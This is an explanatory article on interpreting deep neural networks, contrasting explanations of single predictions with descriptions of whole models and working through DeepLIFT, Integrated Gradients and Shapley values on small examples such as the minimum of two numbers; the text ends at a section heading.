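# Explaining single predictions and describing whole models: sample-aware and sample-agnostic interpretation of deep networks

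## What is the difference between explaining one prediction and describing a whole model?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in numbers that describe a case, such as the pixels of a photograph or the income and debts of a loan applicant, and returns one or more numbers, such as a probability of default. Training sets the parameters automatically from examples, so engineers can print out every one and still not know how the network's output depends on its inputs.

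Some interpretability research explains why a network gave a certain output for a certain input, such as one applicant or one photograph. Other research describes how the output depends on the inputs in general. Most of the scholarship explains single predictions, according to *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022), and so do the best-known tools for deep networks. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, two methods from 2017, each take one input and divide the network's output among that input's parts. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017), a post by the developers of Integrated Gradients on the blog Unofficial Google Data Science, says that the method "does not directly offer any global understanding of the network".

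### Linear models

In a linear model the two tasks are almost the same task, which makes it a good place to start. The model multiplies each input number by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n + b

The input numbers x_i are the features, the coefficients w_i are the weights, and the constant b is the intercept. The coefficient w_i describes the whole model, because raising x_i by one unit changes the output by w_i, whatever the starting value of x_i and the values of the other features. The product w_i x_i describes a single case, and is the amount that the feature added to that case's output. Analysts of linear models routinely inspect these products, as the Unofficial Google Data Science post describes. Together with the intercept, they add up to the prediction, and a strange-looking product can prompt the analyst to check for overfitting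 or for biases in the training data.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2. To decide where to put the next dollar, the person needs the coefficients, which favour the second investment by a factor of nearly ten. Suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, and wants to know where the predicted $115,000 comes from. Multiplying each coefficient by the amount invested shows that $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.) The ranking of the two investments is now reversed, but each ranking is correct for the question being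 asked.

A list of such products is an attribution, which gives each feature's contribution to one output as a number. A contribution has to be measured against a comparison input, called the baseline or reference, which here is having invested nothing. The two contributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

The linear case is easy because we can derive either kind of knowledge from the other. The coefficients determine the attribution for every input. Dividing a single attribution by the input's feature values gives back the coefficients, provided none of those values is zero, and with them the model's behaviour on every other input. However, Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, warn that weights are unreliable measures of importance when the features have different units, and that people may be unable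 to comprehend a very long list of them.

### What changes in a deep network

A deep network stacks many small linear models, with a nonlinear step after each. A layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, computes several weighted sums of them, adds a constant called a bias to each, and passes each result z through a fixed nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. One weighted sum together with its ReLU is a unit, or neuron, and the units between input and output are hidden units. Without the ReLUs, the stack would be equivalent to one linear model, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

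With them, the network is linear only in patches. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, set out the reasoning step by step. Each hidden unit is either on, when its sum is positive, or off. For a given input, write down which units are on; this is the input's activation pattern. Two inputs with the same pattern go through exactly the same arithmetic, because every unit that is on passes its sum along unchanged and every unit that is off contributes nothing. So on the region of inputs that share a pattern, the network is an ordinary linear model. For a network with two hidden layers, its coefficients are the matrix product

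W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1

where each W holds the weights of one layer and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Move the input far enough to flip one unit, and an entry in some D changes, and usually the coefficients with it.

The gradient of a function is the list of rates at which its output changes as each feature changes slightly. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, which is the same at every input and so describes the whole model. In a ReLU network, the gradient at an input equals the coefficients of the region containing that input, so it describes the model only in that region. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) correctly limits this result to a small ball around the input.

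These neighbourhoods can be very small. In a toy example from Sudjianto and colleagues, a network with two inputs and six hidden units divides a square into 22 regions. They also trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units each on credit data from the scoring company FICO, with 9,871 cases and 35 features. The training cases alone, about 7,900 (80 percent of the total), fell into 7,423 regions, each with its own linear model. The network therefore had close to one linear model per training applicant. About 98 percent of the regions held a single case or only cases with the same outcome.

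That collection of 7,423 linear models reproduces the network exactly on its training cases, but nobody could learn from reading it how the network treats, say, income. An exact description of the whole network is therefore available, in a sense, but it is hard to get one that a person can use. The count overstates how varied the network's behaviour is, since neighbouring regions may have nearly the same coefficients. Sudjianto and colleagues regard most of the tiny regions as a redundant by-product of having too many parameters, and they found that merging them sometimes even improved predictions. *REALM* (2026) similarly collapses the regions into a small number of regimes, on each of which the network is approximately linear. The resulting description is easier to read but less exact.

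### Sample-aware and sample-agnostic explanations

A sample-aware explanation is an account of why a model gave its output on one input. A sample-agnostic explanation is an account of how a model's output depends on its inputs in general. Most of the literature uses other words for this distinction. Most surveys, including the one by Du and colleagues, use "local" and "global". Du and colleagues link local explanation to trusting a prediction and global explanation to trusting a model. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) use "input-specific" and "input-agnostic" for image classifiers in *Rethinking interpretation*. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use "input-dependent" and "input-invariant" for language models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

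The common terms "local" and "global" can be misleading. Ancona and colleagues use "local attribution" for the gradient at an input and "global attribution" for contributions measured against a baseline. In a deep network, both concern one input, so both are sample-aware, and what that paper calls a "global attribution method" does not describe the whole model.

Some explanations fall between these two. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, treat the difference as a transition, with "semi-local" explanations that cover a group of similar inputs. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, use "semi-local" for explanations of a whole category or concept, such as what a classifier relies on to recognise birds.

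The distinction matters because people ask both kinds of question. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, uses "Why did my loan get rejected?" as its stock example of a local question, and adds that answers to such questions do not lead to an understanding of the whole system. The applicant may not need that understanding, since she wants to know which of her own figures counted against her. A regulator is more likely to ask whether the model ever uses postcode. One applicant whose score changes when only her postcode is changed proves that it does, but a thousand applicants whose scores stay the same under that test do not prove that it never does, because postcode may still affect the score for applicants with different inputs.

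*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability for language models, describes which explanations different audiences need. Customers and physicians need local explanations because a particular decision affects them or their patient, while scientists and business decision-makers generally want global ones. Developers want either, depending on whether they are investigating an unusual case or improving a component.

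The same difficulty arises inside a network. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a researcher who finds that, on one text, an internal signal for Polish surnames switches on a later signal. Even if this result is correct for that text, it doesn't show whether English surnames would also switch on the later signal, or whether there are texts where the Polish-surname signal is active but the later one stays off.

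### Two grades of sample-agnostic explanation

Many explanations called "global" still depend on data. Permutation importance, which Du and colleagues describe, is typical. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases in a test set and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. The result describes the model's behavior across that test set, not on any single case. If a lending model uses postcode only for applicants under 21, and the test set contains none, the measured importance of postcode is zero. An explanation that averages over a chosen set or distribution of inputs is a dataset-level explanation.

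Researchers disagree about how much this dependence matters. Akhtar and Jalwana count it as a defect because, they argue, an explanation built from features extracted from a dataset is intrinsically biased towards that data. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* does not treat it as one, because it defines a global explanation as one that covers the entire data distribution. That definition has some merit, since a bank cares about the applicants it actually gets, and an average that gives equal weight to impossible ones (a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment) would be of little use. But the definition leaves open what the model would do with applicants unlike those in the data.

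A weight-based explanation does not require a choice of data, because the analyst reads it from the network's learned parameters. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes nearly the same distinction between the full set of parameters, which is independent of specific inputs, and patterns that an analyst finds by pooling heatmaps over a whole dataset. For example, if every weight that leads out of the postcode feature is zero, the analyst can conclude without any applicant data that the model never uses postcode for any applicant. But a large weight does not prove that the model uses a feature, because the weight may feed a unit that never turns on.

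Dunefsky and colleagues show that this can come close to the linear model. They replace some of a language model's layers with transcoders, which are sparse substitutes trained to reproduce a layer's output using units that are easier to interpret. The direct contribution of one such unit to a later one is then a product of two numbers. The first corresponds to x_i and is how active the earlier unit is on the current text. The second corresponds to w_i and comes from the weights alone, so it is the same for every text.

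The case for describing the whole model is strongest when nobody knows what to look for. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which proposes that language models read the weights of other networks, calls methods that must run the model on specific inputs "fundamentally reactive" because they cannot reveal a hidden behaviour unless the investigator already knows which inputs to try. However, weights alone do not show what matters for a particular input. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traced the internal connections a language model used on the prompt "The team completed all" and compared them with the connections visible in the weights. Two strong connections appeared in both, but the trace also contained others that depended on the preceding words.

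### A function small enough to check

A function of two inputs is enough to separate the two kinds of explanation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that presents DeepLIFT, use the minimum of two numbers, which a network can compute with a single ReLU:

f(x1, x2) = min(x1, x2) = x1 - ReLU(x1 - x2)

When x1 is smaller, x1 - x2 is negative, the ReLU is off, and the output is x1. When x1 is larger, the ReLU is on and subtracts x1 - x2, which leaves x2. The inputs (0.3, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3) both give 0.3, the first with the ReLU off and the second with it on. The baseline here is (0, 0), the one Shrikumar and colleagues use. Averages are taken over x1 and x2 varying independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

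The smaller input determines the function's output, and changing the larger input has no effect as long as it remains the larger. This rule is a complete sample-agnostic explanation of the function, and nobody has a comparable explanation for most networks.

The rule also contains an interaction, the part of a model's output that no sum of single-feature effects can express. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 leaves min(x1, x2) unchanged when x1 is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when x1 is 1. In a sum of single-feature effects, the change would be the same for every value of x1. The function has two regions, and in each it is linear and equal to one of the inputs. But the coefficients from either region, applied everywhere, give the wrong output on half of the unit square.

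## How do DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients explain a single prediction?

In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by its value. Gradient × input extends this to deep networks by replacing the coefficients with the gradient at the input. This can go badly wrong, even in a network with a single ReLU, because the gradient measures how the output changes at only one point. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both fix this by measuring the change over the whole distance from a baseline to the input.

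### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, use this function to show the problem:

f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x)

Suppose a function has one feature, x, and its output equals x from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output has risen by 1, and x must have contributed all of that increase because it is the only feature. But the function is flat, or saturated, at x = 2, so the gradient and gradient × input are both 0. The gradient is correct, since a slight change to x would have no effect, but it does not measure what x has already contributed.

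Sundararajan and colleagues turn this into a requirement called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Gradient × input violates this requirement. Ancona and colleagues proved that the standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method, is identical to gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, so it violates sensitivity in those networks too.

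Removing features one at a time can also miss features that matter. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so an analyst who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters.

The gradient can also jump. For ReLU(x - 10), it goes from 0 to 1 as x passes 10. Just below 10, gradient × input gives x a contribution of 0. Just above 10, it gives x a contribution of slightly more than 10, but the output is still almost 0 because the constant -10 inside the ReLU cancels nearly all of that contribution.

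### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT compares two runs of the network. The analyst chooses a reference input, which plays the part of the baseline, and records how active every unit is when the network processes it. The analyst then runs the network on the actual input. For each unit t, the difference between the two activations is Δt, its difference from reference. DeepLIFT divides the output's difference among the input features, so that

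C(x_1, t) + C(x_2, t) + … + C(x_n, t) = Δt

where C(x_i, t) is the contribution of feature i to t. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta, and it is the same as completeness.

To get from the output back to the features through many layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. The multiplier from x to t is the contribution divided by the difference that produced it:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

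It resembles a gradient, except that it is a slope over a finite step. Multipliers combine from layer to layer by the same chain rule as gradients do. If the features x_i feed hidden units y_j, which feed the output z, then

m(x_i, z) = sum over j of m(x_i, y_j) × m(y_j, z)

A single backward pass through the network therefore gives the multipliers for all features. This requires only a rule for each kind of step.

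The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If y = w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n + b, the contribution of x_i to Δy is w_i Δx_i, and the multiplier is w_i. The bias b is the same in both runs and drops out. The Rescale rule covers a nonlinearity with one input, such as a ReLU. All of the change in its output must come from its one input, so the multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input. (When the change in input is close to zero, the software uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.)

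In the saturation example, 1 - x goes from 1 at the reference to -1 at the input, a difference of -2. The ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a difference of -1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The multiplier from x to 1 - x is -1, and the final subtraction also has a multiplier of -1. The product of the three is 0.5, and multiplying by Δx = 2 gives x a contribution of 1, the same as the change in the output. The jump at the threshold also disappears. With a reference of 0, an input slightly above 10 gets a contribution equal to the small output it produces.

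The analyst still has to choose the reference and which number to explain. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues use an all-black image as the reference, because the background is black. For DNA, they use either the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results. Classifiers usually end with a function such as the sigmoid, which squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the score before this step, because squeezing can shrink an input's contribution even when the input grows. If the score is x1 + x2 and the reference is (0, 0), x1 contributes 0.5 to the squeezed output for the input (50, 0) but only 0.25 for (100, 100), although x1 has doubled.

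### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients needs no special rules for the layers inside the network. It moves the input along a straight line from the baseline x' to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x - x')) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1.

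Completeness follows from calculus. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of (x_i - x'_i) times the gradient for feature i. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives f(x) - f(x'), and integrating each term of the sum separately gives the attributions. The original proof assumed only that the network is differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this assumption is too weak. A ReLU network has creases where its linear regions meet and the gradient is undefined. The creases take up no volume, but the line might run along one. Their corrected proof covers networks whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point on the line.

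Computers approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Because of completeness, the analyst can check the approximation by adding up the attributions, and use more points if the total is off. In the saturation example, where the true value is 1, 10 points give 0.8 and 100 points give 0.98 (counting the slope at the kink as 0).

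The baseline should produce a score near zero and carry no signal. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros for text models, although no actual text corresponds to that vector. A feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a picture of a blackbird, where a black baseline assigns zero attribution to the bird's black pixels even though they may help identify it.

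In the 2017 paper, the method also revealed faults in models. A model that classified questions by answer type had sensibly learned to associate "how many" with numeric answers, but it also associated "charles" with yes/no questions. In a chemistry model, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because a design error kept the network from fully combining the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

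### The minimum of two numbers

The methods fall into two groups by how they explain the function min(x1, x2) = x1 - ReLU(x1 - x2). An example is the input (1, 3), where the output is 1, with the baseline (0, 0).

At (1, 3), the ReLU's input goes from 0 to -2 and its output stays at 0, so its multiplier under the Rescale rule is 0. Only the direct term x1 is left, and the attribution is (1, 0). Integrated Gradients follows the points (α, 3α), where x1 is always the smaller number and the gradient is (1, 0), so it also gives (1, 0). At (3, 1), the ReLU is on and its multiplier is 1. x1 contributes 3 directly and -3 through the ReLU, which cancel out, and both methods give (0, 1).

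Shrikumar and colleagues consider these answers misleading, because the output depends on both inputs. At (3, 1), x2 matters only because it offsets part of x1 inside the ReLU. If x1 were 0, x2 would have no effect at all. DeepLIFT's third rule, RevealCancel, is meant to bring out such dependencies. It groups the contributions to a ReLU's input into a positive part Δz+ and a negative part Δz-, and asks what each part does both with and without the other. With g for the ReLU and z0 for its input at the reference, the positive part receives

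Δy+ = ½ [g(z0 + Δz+) - g(z0)] + ½ [g(z0 + Δz- + Δz+) - g(z0 + Δz-)]

and the negative part receives the same expression with the two parts exchanged. At (1, 3) the positive part is 1, from x1, and the negative part is -3, from x2. On its own, the positive part raises the ReLU's output by 1, and after the negative part it raises it by 0, so it receives 0.5. The negative part receives -0.5. Since the network subtracts the ReLU, x1 ends up with 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 and x2 with 0.5.

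RevealCancel borrows this averaging from Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where players who have earned something jointly need to divide it. In the version with a baseline, all features start at their baseline values. The analyst switches them to their actual values one at a time, in some order, and credits each feature with the change in output that its switch causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In symbols, for n features,

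φ_i = sum over S of [ |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) - v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. For the minimum there are two orders. At (1, 3), switching x1 first changes nothing, because x2 is still 0, and switching x2 then raises the output to 1. In the other order x1 gets all the credit. The average is 0.5 each.

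| Method | Attribution at (1, 3) | Attribution at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same input and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other, which seems right. The first result identifies the feature that currently limits the output. The second reflects that the output falls to 0 if either feature returns to its baseline. Neither result shows that the model outputs the smaller input. A reader who saw only (1, 0) could not tell whether the model computes the minimum or ignores x2.

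The first answer is also unstable near the diagonal. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1), although the inputs and outputs are almost the same. On the diagonal it is undefined, because the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the crease, where the gradient does not exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) describe the same failure for the maximum in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Replacing the ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth curve makes the attribution at (1, 1) equal to (0.5, 0.5), by symmetry.

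### What it means for a feature to be absent

Shapley values depend on how a feature's absence is defined. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a widely used version called SHAP, in which v(S) is the model's average output over cases that share the known values of the features in S. They proved that for a given v, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three desirable properties, including completeness, but the proof doesn't determine which v to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, applied the averaging version to a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten features. The seven still received non-zero attributions, whereas with a fixed baseline they received zero. The averaging version gave them credit because they were correlated with the features the model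 used, so knowing their values changed the average output.

An error in the same paper illustrates the point. For the minimum at (5, 1), it prints Shapley values of 2.5 and -1.5, but its own definition gives 0.5 each. The printed values result from leaving an absent feature out of the minimum instead of setting it to 0, so that x1 alone yields 5.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and therefore 10,000! possible orders. RevealCancel needs much less computation because it considers only two groups at each ReLU. It matches the Shapley values of the minimum exactly because each group there holds one feature, but in larger networks it is only an approximation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's results as biased estimates of Shapley values with a baseline. An alternative, DASP,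 had less bias in tests but needs at least one model evaluation per feature.

### Equal functions, unequal explanations

Sundararajan and colleagues add a second requirement, implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because gradients depend only on the function. DeepLIFT does not. The 2017 paper's counterexample uses two networks:

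A(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) - 1 - ReLU(x2))

B(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 - 1) - ReLU(x2))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both networks output 0. So A and B compute the same function. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both output 1.

In A, the outer ReLU's input goes from -1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 0.5. The input x1 contributes 3 to this change and x2 contributes -1, and halving these gives attributions of (1.5, -0.5). In B, the outer ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Here x1 contributes only 2, because the inner ReLU has already removed 1, and x2 contributes -1, so the attributions are (2, -1). Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, -0.5) for both.

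The discrepancy comes from the chain rule for multipliers. The slope of a chain of functions is the product of the slopes of its links when those slopes are true gradients, but generally not when they are averages over a finite step. Along the straight line in B, the outer ReLU's input dips to -1/3 and then climbs to 1. The Rescale rule uses only the endpoints, so its calculation omits the dip.

Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built by passing Shapley values through DeepLIFT's multipliers, has the same weakness. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product of three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. Deep SHAP gives attributions of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it multiplies x2 by x3 first. Each input's Shapley value for the whole function is 1/3.

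DeepLIFT's developers accept this criticism in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018), where they give it as a reason why users may not always prefer DeepLIFT. How serious it is depends on what the user wants to know. Training can arrive at A or B by chance, so someone asking how the function depends on x1 should not get 1.5 from one and 2 from the other. The difference may matter less to someone studying how a particular network computes its output.

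### Is the straight line the only choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues justify Integrated Gradients mainly with axioms, which are properties that they think any attribution should have. They chose this approach because they concluded that experimental tests, such as deleting the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring the drop in the model's score, could not distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from the effect of unnatural images. Besides completeness and implementation invariance, the axioms include linearity (the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their attributions) and a dummy property (a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero attribution).

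They then claimed that only path methods have these four properties. A path method integrates the gradient along a route from the baseline to the input, which need not be straight. They also claimed that the straight line is the only route that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable features with equal values in both the input and the baseline get equal attributions. For example, if the function is x1 × x2 and the route runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attribution of x1 is the area under the route and that of x2 is the area above it, so a route that sags below the diagonal gives x2 the larger attribution.

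Both claims are false as stated, but mathematicians have since corrected them. Lundstrom and colleagues traced the first to a theorem about dividing a shared cost among customers. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, but neither condition carries over to neural networks. A route that doubles back has all four properties, yet it can give a negative attribution to a feature of a function that only increases. The corrected claim adds an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which excludes such results and leaves only routes that never double back and averages over such routes.

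Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim by constructing a route that is straight whenever the symmetry condition applies and curved otherwise. They consider the counterexample artificial and see no reason to stop using straight lines. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn added an axiom that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change its attribution. Among methods that use a single route without doubling back, only the straight line satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. The original claim still appears in the literature, for example in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes a curved route.

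None of this rules out Shapley values, which average over many paths that each change one feature at a time. If we split each feature's change from baseline to input into many small steps and compute Shapley values with every step as a separate player, each feature's total approaches its Integrated Gradients value as the steps shrink, at least for smooth functions. This also explains why the two methods disagree about the minimum. With many small steps in random order, x1 and x2 grow roughly in proportion, so at (1, 3) x1 is smaller nearly all the way and gets nearly all the credit. Ordinary Shapley values change each feature in one step, so in each ordering the feature that changes second gets all the credit.

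Choosing between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values requires judging their results on particular functions. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values are 170 and 46. For x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 with both inputs equal to 2, Integrated Gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101, while Shapley values give it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the 100/101 share more equitable, but they doubt that any single attribution method is best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly concludes that the many uniqueness results strengthen the case for the straight-line path, but that the case still depends on assumptions.

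### How closely the two methods agree

The Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients give similar results on ordinary networks. Ancona and colleagues explained why by proving that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule equals (x_i - x'_i) times a modified gradient. This gradient follows the usual chain rule, but replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network, while DeepLIFT averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and multiplies the results. The proof also let programmers implement DeepLIFT by overriding a few gradient functions in standard software.

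To compare the methods, Ancona and colleagues defined a test called sensitivity-n. An attribution method passes if, for every set of n features, their attributions add up to the drop in output when those features are set to the baseline. Completeness is the special case where n is the total number of features. No set of single-feature attributions can pass for every n unless the model behaves linearly. For example, for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1, so the two attributions would each have to equal 1 and also add up to 1.

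Because perfect scores are impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured the correlation between the summed attributions of a set of features and the actual drop in output when those features were removed. They drew 100 random sets of each size for each of about a thousand inputs per dataset. The models classified digits, photographs and film reviews. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored almost the same on most of them, which makes DeepLIFT a good, faster substitute. The exception was a recurrent text model whose units multiply signals together. The Rescale version of DeepLIFT loses even completeness on such models, and Ancona and colleagues advise against using it there. Removing one feature at a time worked best for identifying the few most important features, but did worse as the sets grew.

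In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues ran a related test on hidden units of a digit classifier. They reset the 10 percent of units furthest from their reference activation and compared the change in output with the change that the units' scores predicted. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 256 for Integrated Gradients and 255 for the Rescale rule. Multiplying the plain gradient by the difference from reference also gave 255, so averaging gradients along the line did not reduce the error on this network. DeepLIFT's default setting, which uses RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, had an error of 146. DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds and Integrated Gradients took 564 seconds with 10 steps, though better batching would have narrowed the gap.

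### The experiments of 2017

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on two tasks when they introduced it. The first used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network that classified 99.2 percent of test images correctly. The aim was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3. Each method scored every pixel for both digits, and the researchers erased those that most favoured the original digit, up to 157 pixels (20 percent of the image). They then measured, over 1,000 images, how far the network's odds shifted towards the target digit. DeepLIFT produced the largest shifts with the RevealCancel rule and smaller ones with the Rescale rule. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation is uncommon in this network. The researchers integrated over only 5 or 10 intervals, but the two settings gave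 similar results.

The second task was closer to the minimum. Cells control their genes partly through proteins that bind to short patterns in DNA, called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. A network with three outputs learned to detect GATA1, TAL1, and the presence of both. Because the researchers had placed the motifs themselves, they knew where the importance scores should be high. Like the minimum, the "both" output is high only if two things are present, so each motif should score highly for that output, and more highly when the other is also present.

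Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule all occasionally gave clear copies of the TAL1 motif a total score of zero or less for the "both" output. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, never did. But it gave TAL1 positive importance for the GATA1 output, where TAL1 is irrelevant, and it did not show that the two motifs work together. Scores from gradient × input and guided backpropagation jumped once a motif match passed a certain strength, as expected from the threshold problem, so both methods overrated some weak matches.

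RevealCancel recovered the missed motifs, but it was noisy when applied to every layer. The best results came from using the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. This is probably because convolutional units act as motif detectors, and a detector that stays off has often received only noise. The Rescale rule passes no importance back through such a unit, while RevealCancel may. The experiment supports RevealCancel for dependencies of this kind, though DeepLIFT's developers designed the experiment with such a dependency in mind.

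### Use in 2025 and 2026

DeepLIFT remains closely associated with genomics. *Position* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, lists both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients among the most prevalent tools for interpreting genomic models. They are typically used to score every letter of one DNA sequence for its effect on the predicted activity of a gene. *inMOTIFin* (2025), which presents software for simulating regulatory DNA, plots DeepLIFT scores for a sequence containing both a GATA and a TAL motif, the same pairing used in 2017. Researchers also pool such scores over many sequences to discover motifs, which goes beyond explaining single predictions.

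Integrated Gradients has spread more widely and led to many variants. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) applies one of them to brain scans. Many others change the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaces the straight line with a different path to improve attributions while keeping the original axioms. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a path that follows known causal links between features, but gives up one axiom. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reconsiders how to divide the change in output among the features at each step along the path. Integrated Gradients divides it roughly in proportion to each feature's gradient, while an earlier rival method divides it in proportion to the square of the gradient.

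According to *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026), a network can predict well on new sequences even if its output changes erratically with small changes in its input, because training optimizes for accuracy and not smoothness. This makes gradient-based attributions unstable. The review adds that many genomic models now predict a whole profile of activity along the DNA. The analyst must reduce this profile to one number before computing any attribution, and the choice of number can strongly affect the result.

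## Can explanations of single predictions be trusted as evidence about the model?

A complete attribution only divides the change in the model's output from the baseline to the input among the features. People often use it to answer other questions, such as what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) discusses a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

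Inferences about a model from explanations of single predictions can fail even when the model only computes the minimum of two numbers, x1 and x2. At (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x2 an attribution of zero, although the output depends on x2.

### Completeness against weak dependence

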